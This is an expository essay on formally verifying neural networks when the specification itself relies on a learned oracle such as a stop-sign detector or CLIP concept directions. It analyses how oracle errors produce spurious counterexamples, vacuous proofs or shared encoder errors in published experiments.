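# Exploiting the errors of a neural network used as a specification

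## How a neural network comes to stand inside a specification

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained neural network behaves as it should on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. The field took its methods from software verification and is aimed at safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, aircraft and medical diagnosis. Any such proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the network must do. Some requirements are very hard to state exactly. Every driver understands that a car should brake when there is a stop sign ahead, but nobody can define a stop sign in terms of the pixel values of a camera image.

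One way around this is to use a second neural network to detect the stop sign, and to write the rule in terms of its output. The second network then serves as a *specification oracle*, a learned model whose output determines whether a concept named in a specification counts as present in an input. The network whose behaviour the rule constrains is the *network under verification*, written $f$. With an oracle, engineers can state many properties that they could not state before. However, the specification, which used to be exact, now contains a model learned from data, along with that model's mistakes. The oracle only approximates the *intended meaning*, which is the property as the people who wrote it understand it. An *oracle error* is any input on which the oracle's output differs from the intended meaning.

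Chatbot developers use a similar stand-in called a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score outputs. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score higher. In both cases, a trained network replaces a criterion that nobody managed to write down.

### Proofs and counterexamples

Treat $f$ as a function that turns $n$ input numbers (pixels, say) into $m$ output numbers. A verification problem adds an *input scope* $B$, the set of inputs over which the property has to hold, and a condition $\psi$ on the output. The question is whether

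$$\forall x \in B:\ \psi(f(x)).$$

Testing cannot establish that the condition holds throughout $B$ unless $B$ is small. There are about $10^{616}$ possible greyscale images of just 16 by 16 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. A verifier instead searches for an input in $B$ that breaks the condition. The terms for the result are a little confusing at first, as the introduction to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) shows. "Unsatisfiable" is the good result, because it means that no violating input exists and the property is proved. "Satisfiable" means that the solver found a violating input, which it returns as a counterexample.

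The most studied property is local robustness, which requires that the class $f$ assigns to a correctly classified image $x^*$ stay the same when every pixel may change by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$. A violation is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies it. Fairness is another property of the same form. It requires that two inputs which differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex, get the same output.

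How can a program reason about infinitely many inputs at once? Most verifiers exploit the simplicity of individual neurons. The commonest type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, forms a weighted sum $Y_v$ of its inputs and outputs $X_v$, which equals the sum if the sum is positive and zero if it is not. In logic, that is a pair of linear conditions with a switch between them:

$$(Y_v \le 0 \rightarrow X_v = 0)\ \wedge\ (Y_v > 0 \rightarrow X_v = Y_v).$$

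The conjunction of these conditions over all neurons is a formula that simulates the whole network. A constraint solver can then look for values that satisfy the formula but violate the property. The switches make this search slow, since $k$ of them allow up to $2^k$ combinations, and a good solver has to rule out most of these without trying them. Another family of methods, abstract interpretation, passes a whole region of inputs through the layers together and computes an outer bound on the outputs. This proves the property if everything inside the bound satisfies it. Otherwise the property may still hold, because the bound may be too loose.

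These tools now form a small, competitive field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen tools and 3,618 problem instances. The networks ranged from ones with about a hundred parameters, made only to test the verifiers, to an image classifier with 138 million. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on any tool that reported a violation, because anyone can check an alleged counterexample by running the network on it.

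### Why nobody can write "stop sign" in pixels

Neither robustness nor fairness requires the specification to contain any knowledge of what is in the picture. For robustness, a person has already labelled $x^*$, and the formula extends that label to nearby pictures. However, a general rule about stop signs does not come with a labelled picture.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) starts from the difficulty of writing a formula for a rule such as braking at stop signs. The formula would have to describe, pixel by pixel, the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider add that if someone could write such a formula, machine learning would be unnecessary, because a programmer could turn the formula directly into a detector. The argument is a good one and applies to nearly everything people want from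 a vision system.

Breaking the concept into simpler parts doesn't remove the difficulty, because the parts are also hard to specify. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, use the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", which looks much closer to something a machine could check. But a red sign at dusk is hardly red in its pixel values, and an octagon seen from the side does not project to a regular octagon. The paper uses learned detectors for these attributes as well.

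### Specification networks

In the direct construction, from Xie and colleagues, a network $g$ is trained only to recognise stop signs, and the rule is that if $g(x)$ is "yes", then $f(x)$ must be "decelerate". They call $g$ a *specification network*, that is, an oracle trained for one task. The rule then relates only the outputs of two networks on the same image.

To write such rules down they defined a small language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language), modelled on the notation that computer scientists have used since 1969 to reason about programs. Every NESAL property has the form {pre} assignment {post}. The pre-condition constrains the inputs. The assignment runs the networks and stores what they output. The post-condition is the claim that must then hold. For the stop sign:

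```
{ x1 = x2 }
y1 ← f(x1)  ∧  y2 ← g(x2)
{ y2 = yes  →  y1 = decelerate }
```

The pre-condition here only ensures that both networks receive the same image. Robustness can be written in the same form, using two runs of $f$ and no oracle, so NESAL extends the older kind of specification.

Xie and colleagues also use an autoencoder as an oracle, although it does not recognise objects. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input, and it tends to do badly on inputs unlike its training data. If $g$ is an autoencoder, the condition "the distance between $x$ and $g(x)$ is at most $\varepsilon$" can therefore stand for "this looks like a real image of the relevant kind". Verifiers that search all possible inputs tend to return images that look like static, and adding this condition keeps the solver away from such unrealistic images.

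Xie and colleagues suggest training specification networks for the purpose (with advice on keeping them independent of $f$), sharing them in public repositories, or having regulators and certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV issue them as references. The last option would give a particular set of weights something like the status of a legal standard.

The proof procedure needs surprisingly little that is new. Let $\varphi_f$ be the formula that simulates $f$, neuron by neuron, and $\varphi_g$ the corresponding formula for $g$. The solver receives

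$$\varphi_{pre}\ \wedge\ \varphi_f\ \wedge\ \varphi_g\ \wedge\ \neg\varphi_{post}$$

and looks for values that make all of it true. In the braking example that means an image on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs anything other than "decelerate". If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such image exists and $f$ has the property. (Theorem 1 in the paper has "satisfiable" at this point, which is a slip; its background section has the logic the right way round.) If the formula is satisfiable, the solution contains the image.

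That formula does not logically distinguish $g$, the network used as the specification, from $f$, the network being verified. Xie and colleagues note that this is convenient because it lets them reuse existing solvers. It also means that a solver searching for a violation can find one through a blind spot in $f$ or a false alarm in $g$, and nothing in the formula makes it favor either.

They built their prototype on Marabou, an existing solver for ReLU networks. They gave it an input language that accepts several networks, bookkeeping to track which variable belongs to which network, and a way to report counterexamples that involve more than one network. They had to modify the solver in 2022 because VNN-LIB, the field's common query format, assumed a single network with a single input and output. People got around that limit by merging networks into one file before verification. *VNN-LIB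 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) has since given the format a formal grammar in which one query can declare several networks and relate their outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format, and the tools could handle most of them. An oracle inside a specification is therefore no longer unusual for verification software.

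The 2022 experiments were small. Xie and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs, and posed 2,200 verification tasks with a limit of half an hour each. The property closest to the braking rule required $f$ to output $c$ whenever $g$ recognises class $c$. The solver refuted it for the digit networks (one run timed out) and proved it for all the traffic-sign networks. Another property, that two networks of possibly different architecture agree to within a given error, failed everywhere. The failures are unsurprising, because Xie and colleagues did nothing in training to make any property hold.

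A third property used the autoencoder to require that $f$ be confident whenever an image resembled the training data. This property also failed everywhere. Without the autoencoder, the solver returned mostly random noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one counterexample that looked close to a real digit. The counterexamples they chose to print were far more meaningful when the autoencoder was included. A couple of selected pictures is weak evidence, though one would expect the autoencoder to have this effect.

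### Concepts as directions in CLIP

Each new concept needs its own specification network $g$, with its own training data, and the solver has to handle every neuron of $g$ as well as every neuron of $f$. The networks in those experiments had at most about a hundred hidden neurons each, and the traffic-sign images were 16 by 16 pixels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid both problems by using one large, general oracle for all concepts and formulating the mathematics so that the solver never has to handle most of the oracle.

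The oracle is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI. CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. In each training step CLIP received a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, and the training adjusted both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs became more similar and the $N^2 - N$ false pairs less so. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings,

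$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

CLIP can classify images into categories for which it had no labelled training set. You write a caption for each category ("a photo of a truck", "a photo of a cat"), embed the captions and the image, and pick the caption closest to the image. Mangal and colleagues do the same with attributes instead of classes. For the concept "wheels", they insert the word into about seventy caption templates, including ones for photographs, sketches, blurry pictures and cartoons, then embed the captions and average the results. This average is the *concept direction* for wheels, and computing it requires no labelled images. The method comes from *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023).

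The strength of a concept in an image is then the cosine between the image's embedding and the concept direction. Mangal and colleagues call the function that supplies these strengths the *concept representation map*, or *rep*:

$$rep(con)(x) = \cos\big(g_{img}(x),\ \overline{con}\big),$$

where $g_{img}$ is CLIP's image encoder and $\overline{con}$ the concept direction. A bare number of this kind means little, because there is no obvious threshold above which an image "has" wheels. So they compare. The basic statement in their specification language, Con_spec, is the *strength predicate* "wheels > ears", which holds for an image when *rep* gives wheels a higher strength than ears. Con_spec combines such comparisons with statements about which class $f$ predicts, using "and", "or" and "not". A typical specification is

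$$predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears,$$

in words: whenever the classifier outputs "truck", wheels must be more strongly present in the picture than ears. They describe properties of this form as formal explanations, a check that the model calls something a truck for the right reasons. Con_spec can also express that an image has a concept outright, but only by way of comparisons: the concept must beat every other concept on a list, which in practice contains the irrelevant ones.

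All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to one direction. Mangal and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that CLIP's training aligns matching images and captions. However, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that many vision models learn the same concept separately for each regime of inputs, and that a single direction valid across regimes emerges only as the locally linear structure gets stronger. If a model represents wheels on trucks partly separately from wheels on toy cars, an average over captions will fit some images better than others.

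### From ResNet to CLIP by a linear map

So far, *rep* describes how CLIP represents an image. The aim is to verify a different network, $f$, but a solver could not feasibly handle both $f$ and CLIP's image encoder. Mangal and colleagues avoid this problem in two steps.

They split $f$ into an encoder $f_{enc}$, which does the heavy work of turning pixels into an embedding, and a head $f_{head}$, which turns the embedding into a class. Then they borrow an observation from Moayeri and colleagues, who found that the embeddings of one vision model can often be predicted from those of another by an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. One fits the matrix $M$ and the shift $d$ by least squares, minimising the average of

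$$\|M f_{enc}(x) + d - g_{img}(x)\|^2$$

over a set of training images. After that, $M f_{enc}(x) + d$ serves as a substitute for CLIP's own embedding of the image, and *rep* can work from $f$'s embedding alone.

The resulting theorem is that $f$ satisfies a Con_spec specification over a scope $B$ exactly when its head satisfies the same specification over the embeddings of $B$. Neither encoder appears in the proof. Because the theorem is about the *rep* built with the affine map, it holds even if the map is inaccurate, although the *rep* is then poor.

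What remains for the solver is remarkably simple when the head is a single linear layer. Let $w$ be the embedding that $f$ computes, with 512 entries in the case they studied. To look for a violation of "predict truck implies wheels > ears", the solver needs a $w$ that meets these conditions:

- Every entry $w_i$ lies between a lower and an upper limit, which together define the scope.
- The head scores "truck" at least as high as each of the nine other classes, which gives nine linear inequalities.
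- With $z = Mw + d$, the cosine of $z$ with "ears" exceeds the cosine of $z$ with "wheels".

The last condition compares two cosines, which are not linear because they involve the length of $z$. That length is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves $z \cdot \hat q_{ears} > z \cdot \hat q_{wheels}$, where $\hat q$ is a concept direction scaled to length one. Everything is then linear in $w$, and the off-the-shelf optimiser SCIP solved each problem in a few seconds at most. This works only when the condition compares two concepts. A statement such as "the cosine with wheels is above 0.3" would not be linear, because the length of $z$ would remain.

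### The RIVAL10 case study

Mangal and colleagues tried this on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes (truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, equine, deer, frog and bird). People had marked each photograph for 18 attributes such as wheels, wings, hairy and metallic. The network under verification was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier that was 96.73% accurate on the test images. CLIP, which used captions to classify the images, was 98.79% accurate.

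An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images of that class are annotated with it. Each pairing of a relevant attribute with an irrelevant one gives one strength predicate that ought to hold for the class. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall) and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 predicates. Frogs have one relevant attribute, "wet", and 17 predicates. The ten classes have 522 predicates in total. In ordinary use, a domain expert would supply the predicates instead.

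The affine map from ResNet18 to CLIP had an $R^2$ of 0.786 on test images, meaning that it predicted roughly four-fifths of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. The error is large enough that a few images, including a photograph of a plane, get a different class from the mapped embedding than from CLIP's own.

To test the quality of *rep*, Mangal and colleagues computed a *satisfaction probability* for each predicate about a class, which is the fraction of that class's test images on which the predicate holds. With an ideal *rep*, it would be 1 for every sensible predicate. For trucks, the values were consistently high except for predicates involving "text", and other classes showed similar results. The version that uses the affine map showed the same trends as CLIP alone. They took this as strong evidence that *rep* is high quality.

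That conclusion seems a bit generous. The test measures whether truck photographs score higher on wheels than on ears, not whether the wheels score depends on the wheels. Suppose the direction for "wheels" responded mostly to roads, or to the general look of a truck. A road would then be a *spurious cue*, a feature that usually accompanies a concept and that a model uses in its place. The satisfaction probabilities would probably look just as good, since nearly every truck photograph has both wheels and a road. A sharper test compares images that have an attribute with images that lack it. Moayeri and colleagues had run one on RIVAL10 with their version of the method and reported an AUROC of 0.8, which means that a randomly chosen image with the attribute outscores a randomly chosen image without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is respectable for a method that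 needs no labelled examples, but rather imprecise for defining the terms of a formal proof.

For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images. In their experiment on CLIP as its own classifier, this left 37 predicates for trucks, about half of the original 72, and 32 for cars. They limited the scope of the proofs to boxes in the embedding space, because most possible inputs are meaningless and nobody knows how to describe "realistic images" exactly. For ResNet18, they took all training images that the network classifies as trucks, recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 embedding entries, and included everything in between. They also tried a tighter box, using only correctly classified images, and a collection of smaller boxes (11 for trucks, 10 for cars), each built around images that activate the network's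 neurons in a similar pattern.

Because the yes-or-no answers were mostly discouraging, they also used SCIP to find the largest margin by which a predicate could fail within a box. For every specification, the violations were smaller in the tighter box than in the wide one, and smaller still in the small boxes. On the wide box for trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, while "wheels > colored-eyes" could fail by a large margin. Three of the small boxes showed no violations, but each contained only one valid input. When CLIP was its own classifier and the boxes were centred on the average embedding of a class, the solver found a counterexample in every case. The worst violation grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the boxes widened from a quarter of a standard deviation to two.

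Mangal and colleagues report that properties hold only in small regions, much as with local robustness. They attribute many of the violations to noise in the scope. This explanation has some merit, because a box built from the extremes of 512 separate entries contains an enormous number of combinations that no photograph would produce. Still, the original promise was a proof about trucks in general, and the case study delivers something closer to a proof about the immediate surroundings of particular truck pictures. Mangal and colleagues also state explicitly that any such proof is sound only relative to *rep*.

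### Oracles outside of proof

Later work has mostly kept the oracle but relaxed the requirement for proof. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with Mangal's, reused the same ResNet18, data and strength predicates. They collected statistics on which predicates hold for correctly and incorrectly classified images, then flagged new inputs whose predicate patterns resembled those of the incorrectly classified images. They detected about 80% of both ordinary misclassifications and adversarial examples.

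Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, monitor robots while they work. Their oracle compares the embedding of the current camera image with embeddings of a few reference pictures, and a predicate holds when the distance is below a calibrated threshold. In one example, the rule is that the object must stay ungrasped, the threshold is 0.409, and the distances over four time steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises the alarm at the fourth step, when the gripper has in fact closed on the object.

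Dankworth and colleagues criticise both founding constructions. Separate specification networks, they argue, add training effort and move the check further away from what $f$ itself has learned. CLIP brings in the ambiguity of language and is imprecise about terms that look alike, such as circle and octagon, which matters for recognising stop signs. They prefer to attach small linear detectors for "red" and "octagonal" to the hidden layers of $f$, trained on a modest number of labelled examples. Those detectors are also learned models, so, as Dankworth and colleagues acknowledge, an altered image that breaks the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" may mean either that $f$ has missed a stop sign or that the sign has turned grey and the detector for "red" still fires.

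## What a proof shows when the specification can be wrong

Suppose a verifier reports that $f$ brakes on every image in which $g$ detects a stop sign. How much does that establish about braking at stop signs? The question needs a symbol for whatever $g$ is supposed to approximate. Let $h(x)$ be true when the image $x$ really contains a stop sign, as the people who wrote the rule would judge it. Nobody can write $h$ down as a formula, but it can still appear in an argument. The intended property is

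$$\forall x \in B:\ h(x) \rightarrow f(x) = \text{decelerate},$$

and the property that the verifier proved is

$$\forall x \in B:\ g(x) = \text{yes} \rightarrow f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

Now take any image in $B$ that violates the intended property, so that there is a sign and $f$ does not brake. If $g$ had output "yes" on this image, $f$ would have braked, because the proof covers that case. So $g$ output "no", which was a mistake. This gives

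$$\{x \in B : h(x) \wedge f(x) \ne \text{decelerate}\}\ \subseteq\ \{x \in B : h(x) \wedge g(x) = \text{no}\}.$$

The same reasoning works for any rule that uses the oracle's verdict on each input. If the rule holds with $g$'s verdict and fails with $h$'s, the two verdicts must differ on that input. A proof therefore establishes that $f$ can violate the intended property only on inputs where the oracle is wrong. It doesn't establish how many such inputs there are, or whether $f$ fails on them. The set on the right is empty if the oracle is perfect, and contains every stop sign in $B$ if the oracle always outputs "no".

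Mangal and colleagues attach this condition to their own proofs, which they call "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates" by *rep*. They offer some reasons to accept the condition. They expect *rep* to improve as vision-language models grow, they test it statistically, and they would not try to verify a concept that the model represents badly. The last policy would exclude a concept like "text", which did visibly poorly on trucks, but it is less useful against a rare error in a concept that does well on average.

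Moreover, $h$ may not be well defined everywhere. People could disagree about a sign half hidden by a branch, or a photograph of a stop sign on a billboard, and it is unclear what would count as an oracle error on such images. The argument above applies wherever the people who wrote the rule would agree on the answer.

### Which oracle errors do harm

An oracle can miss a concept that is present or detect one that is absent. If $g$ misses a sign, the "if" part of the braking rule is false, so the rule requires nothing of $f$. The verifier will still report a proof, even if the car drives straight on. If $g$ mistakes a red balloon for a sign, $f$ may correctly keep driving, but this breaks the rule, and the solver can return the balloon as a counterexample. This is a *spurious counterexample*, a reported violation caused by an oracle error rather than a fault in $f$.

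The rule "if $f$ predicts truck, then wheels > ears" puts the concepts in the "then" part, which reverses the effects of the oracle's errors. Suppose $f$ classifies a dog as a truck. The rule should expose this mistake, since a dog has ears and no wheels. But if the oracle wrongly rates wheels above ears, the rule appears to hold and a bad $f$ can pass. If the oracle instead fails to rate wheels above ears for a truck that $f$ classified correctly, the result is a spurious counterexample.

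| Rule | Oracle misses the sign or the wheels | Oracle wrongly detects the sign or the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| If $g$ detects a stop sign, $f$ brakes | An unsafe $f$ can pass | Spurious counterexample |
| If $f$ predicts truck, wheels > ears | Spurious counterexample | A wrong $f$ can pass |

Negation again reverses the effects of missed and false detections. One of the example rules from Mangal and colleagues requires $f$ to output "truck" or "car" whenever an image has the concepts metallic and wheels and lacks the concept ears. The rule doesn't apply if the oracle misses the wheels or detects ears where there are none.

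Developers therefore can't make an oracle safe for every purpose by tuning it in one direction. If the braking rule were the only one, they could lower $g$'s threshold and accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. But Dankworth and colleagues use the concept "octagonal" in two rules. The rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" becomes too weak if the detector misses octagons. If the detector reports octagons where there are none, the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" becomes too weak, because $f$ may then call a round sign a stop sign without breaking it.

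The two errors in the braking rule also differ in how easily people can notice them. A spurious counterexample comes with a picture, and a person can look at it and see a balloon. Running both networks on the picture, the usual check for a counterexample, would only confirm that the written rule is broken. A missed sign produces no picture, just the answer "unsatisfiable". Developers will therefore probably spend their time correcting false alarms, and the obvious correction, a stricter $g$, makes misses more likely.

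The autoencoder that Xie and colleagues use to keep the solver on realistic images is also an oracle in the "if" part. It prevents spurious counterexamples such as images of static, which contain no stop sign or digit, so any detection by $g$ is a false alarm. The harmful error is to reproduce a real image badly. A stop sign covered in snow might look so unlike the training data that it falls outside the property's scope, and then the proof does not cover it. Xie and colleagues write that any counterexample to the filtered property comes from the underlying data distribution "as captured by the autoencoder", and this qualification applies equally to proofs.

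### When one encoding error corrupts both the label and the concept

Reading concepts from $f$'s own embedding, as in the CLIP construction, creates a problem that a separate stop-sign detector does not have. It already shows up in a toy example with embeddings of just two numbers, $w = (w_1, w_2)$. Let the map from $f$'s embeddings to CLIP's be the identity, so that it changes nothing. Let the concept direction for wheels be $(1, 0)$ and the one for ears $(0, 1)$. The two concept strengths are then

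$$\cos(w, \text{wheels}) = \frac{w_1}{\|w\|}, \qquad \cos(w, \text{ears}) = \frac{w_2}{\|w\|},$$

and "wheels > ears" holds exactly when $w_1 > w_2$. Finally, let $f$ output "truck" whenever $w_1 - w_2 \ge 0.1$.

The proof that "predict truck implies wheels > ears" takes one line: if $w_1 - w_2 \ge 0.1$, then $w_1 > w_2$. It holds for every $w$ in the plane, without restricting $w$ to a box, which makes it a far stronger result than anyone obtained for ResNet18.

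Given a photograph of a dog, a good encoder might produce something like $(0.2, 0.9)$. Suppose that $f$'s encoder produces $(0.8, 0.3)$ instead. The difference is 0.5, so $f$ outputs "truck". The strength of wheels is 0.94 and the strength of ears is 0.35, so the rule is satisfied. The proof contains no mistake, but $f$ has classified a dog as a truck for reasons that the specification counts as right.

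This happens because both sides of the rule depend on the photograph only through $w$. When the encoder gets $w$ wrong, the label and the concept go wrong together. The proof doesn't use the encoder, so it would also hold for an encoder with random weights, or for one that maps every photograph to $(0.8, 0.3)$. The solver only checks that $f$'s head is consistent with the concept directions. This check can find a head that outputs "truck" when the embedding points towards ears, but not an embedding that misrepresents the photograph.

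If CLIP's own encoder processed the dog photograph, it might produce the $(0.2, 0.9)$, and the rule would fail as it should. Mangal and colleagues point out that reading concepts from $f$'s embedding gives the same result as reading them from CLIP's if the affine map reproduces CLIP's embedding on every possible image. They call this condition faithful alignment and acknowledge that their map does not meet it. They answer that *rep* needs statistical validation anyway, so one can validate the mapped version directly. But they validated it on test images that $f$ nearly always classifies correctly. The encoder fails badly enough to matter on only a few percent of the images, so a *rep* that was wrong on all of them would still have a good average.

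The same paper contains a real case of a shared error, a photograph of a plane that ResNet18 classifies as a ship. CLIP classifies the photograph correctly, but its classifier outputs "ship" when given ResNet18's embedding after the affine map. For a second photograph, of a ship, ResNet18 and the mapped embedding both give "frog" while CLIP gives "ship". Mangal and colleagues present the pictures as evidence that the alignment isn't faithful. The pictures also fit the toy example, since the reading taken from $f$'s embedding repeats $f$'s mistake. The paper reports the class for each picture but not the strength of each concept, so the pictures don't show that a particular rule, such as "ship implies wet > wings", still held despite the error.

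Hu and colleagues used CLIP to estimate how many of ResNet18's errors came from its encoder and how many from its head. ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. In 61 of the 145, CLIP's classifier gave a wrong class when it received ResNet18's mapped embedding, so the fault was probably in the encoder. In the other 84, it still gave the right class, which points to a fault in the head. A rule over concepts has a fair chance of exposing the 84 errors, but a much poorer chance of exposing the 61. The split is rough, because when Hu and colleagues deliberately damaged one block inside the encoder, their method assigned 3,064 of the resulting errors to the head and only 1,183 to the encoder.

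For images that an attacker had altered slightly to fool ResNet18, the encoder's share rose to 93%. Hu and colleagues then evaluated the truck predicates on the altered images that ResNet18 wrongly classified as trucks, and most of the predicates held. Like the dog in the toy example, these images mostly satisfy the rules for the class that $f$ wrongly assigns them. The embeddings did contain some sign of the error, because predicates relevant to other classes held at more erratic rates. Hu and colleagues built a runtime detector that uses this sign, but a specification that contains only the truck predicates would not detect it.

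Rules that run from concept to label have the opposite weakness. Dankworth and colleagues observe that an attack that makes "red" disappear may also make "stop sign" disappear. The rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" then holds, because its "if" part is false. They prove that the outputs that break such a rule are a subset of ordinary misclassifications. This helps them search for illogical behaviour, because the search space is smaller, but it makes the rule less useful as a guarantee, because every misclassification in which the concept disappears with the label satisfies it. There is a little evidence in the RIVAL10 data that concepts do disappear with the label. Hu and colleagues traced the misclassification of eight trucks to the encoder, and on those images ten of the truck predicates, including "wheels > tail", held 25 to 45 percentage points less often than on correctly classified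 trucks. This is the expected direction, though eight images is a small sample.

A specification network $g$ that is separate from $f$ doesn't share its encoder, but the two can still fail on the same inputs. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings. The containment at the start of this section supports this advice, because a failure of $f$ to brake at a sign shows up as a counterexample only if $g$ detects that sign. The more the two networks' errors overlap, the easier it is to prove the rule for a faulty $f$.

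A specification made from $f$ itself, as proposed in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022), is at the far end of this scale. For each handwritten digit, Geng and colleagues list the neurons that are on for at least a share $\delta$ of the digit's training images, and those that are off for at least that share. These neurons and their states form an activation pattern, and an image follows the pattern if it puts every listed neuron in its listed state. With $\delta = 0.99$, the solver Marabou proved that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set, or 84%. Geng and colleagues suggest that it serves, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit.

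They also print a test image labelled 7 for which this verified pattern gives a 1. If the label is right, the proof guarantees that the network gets this image wrong. They think such images reveal problems in the dataset, since people also see the other digit in them. They may well be right, but the proof gives no way to distinguish a mislabelled 1 from a real 7 that the network misclassifies.

### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

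Geng and colleagues could make their patterns stricter by lowering $\delta$, which adds neurons to the list. This keeps out the wrong images, but it also keeps out most of the right ones. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives the following, out of 10,000 test images:

| $\delta$ | Images that follow the pattern of their own digit | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
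| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

In the bottom row the patterns make no mistakes, but a rule built on them would apply to fewer than one image in twelve. The extreme case is *vacuous satisfaction*, in which a conditional property holds only because its "if" part is never true. If $g$ never detects a stop sign, then every $f$ satisfies "whenever $g$ detects a stop sign, $f$ brakes". Likewise, a classifier that never outputs "truck" satisfies every specification that begins with "predict truck implies".

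Hardware engineers have known about this problem for decades. The standard example, which *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) uses, is the requirement that every request eventually receive an acknowledgement. A system that never produces a request meets this requirement vacuously. The paper quotes researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. They reported that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Commercial hardware tools now routinely check for vacuous passes, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that supervises AI agents.

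The best result in the neuro-symbolic experiments looks a little puzzling. Xie and colleagues proved that their traffic-sign networks output class $c$ whenever $g$ detects it. They trained five pairs of networks for each of ten classes, and the pre-condition, "true", places no restriction on the image. So for all fifty pairs, $f$ agrees with $g$ whenever $g$ detects the sign in any possible 16 by 16 pixel image, including static. One would normally expect two separately trained networks to disagree somewhere in a space that large, as the digit networks did.

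Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution of the traffic-sign images is responsible. This is plausible, since the sign networks had 256 inputs and the digit networks 784, so there were fewer directions in which the region where $g$ outputs "yes" could extend beyond the region where $f$ outputs $c$. However, the other two properties failed for every traffic-sign network at the same resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. Those properties are arguably harder to satisfy, since one requires $f$ to be confident and the other requires two networks to produce nearly equal numbers.

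$g$ may also have output "yes" rarely or never, though this is only a conjecture. The traffic-sign detectors had just three hidden layers of five neurons each, compared with three layers of ten for the digits. If ten classes are equally common, a detector for one class that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time, so training can easily settle near that solution. The solver would return "unsatisfiable" whether or not the detectors had failed like this. It would be strange if all fifty had, and somebody would probably have noticed. It is more plausible that each $g$ outputs "yes" only in a small region well inside the one where $f$ outputs $c$. The property would then not be vacuous, but it would cover few of the signs that a driver would recognise. Xie and colleagues have put their specification networks online, so anyone can run them on photographs of the relevant signs and count the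 "yes" outputs.

### Accuracy on average and claims about every input

The proof might still be trustworthy if the oracle makes few mistakes. CLIP misclassifies only about one in a hundred of the RIVAL10 test images, and a dedicated stop-sign detector could presumably do better.

It makes the proof worth something, and the containment from the beginning of the section gives the amount. Once the braking rule has been proved, every sign at which $f$ fails to brake is a sign that $g$ misses. So for any probability distribution over the images in $B$,

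$$P(f \text{ fails to brake} \mid \text{sign})\ \le\ P(g \text{ misses} \mid \text{sign}).$$

In words, $f$ responds to stop signs at least as reliably as $g$ detects them. Suppose someone tests $g$ on 5,000 independent photographs of stop signs and it detects them all. By a standard rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that $g$'s miss rate on such photographs is below about $3/5000$, or 0.06%. Because of the proof, the same bound applies to how often $f$ fails to respond to them.

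For a single $f$, a sceptic could fairly object that testing $f$ directly on the same 5,000 photographs would work as well. But the oracle's test results can be reused. If a certification body tests one reference detector very thoroughly, every manufacturer who proves the rule against it can use the resulting bound, including for later versions of $f$. The CLIP construction allows less reuse, because the mapped *rep* depends on $f$'s encoder, so a new encoder needs a new map and a new validation.

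The bound is still only about averages, and it holds only for the kind of images used to test the oracle. For example, Hu and colleagues found that the version of CLIP in the RIVAL10 study fell to 14.8% accuracy under changes in brightness, which a car encounters when it drives into the evening.

Even without such a shift, an average can hide a systematic failure. A detector that is 99.9% accurate on photographs of stop signs could miss every sign with a certain sticker on it, if fewer than one sign in a thousand has the sticker. The verified rule applies "for all $x$ in $B$", and a car's owner would probably take this to include signs with stickers. For those signs, the proof gives no protection beyond what $g$ provides.

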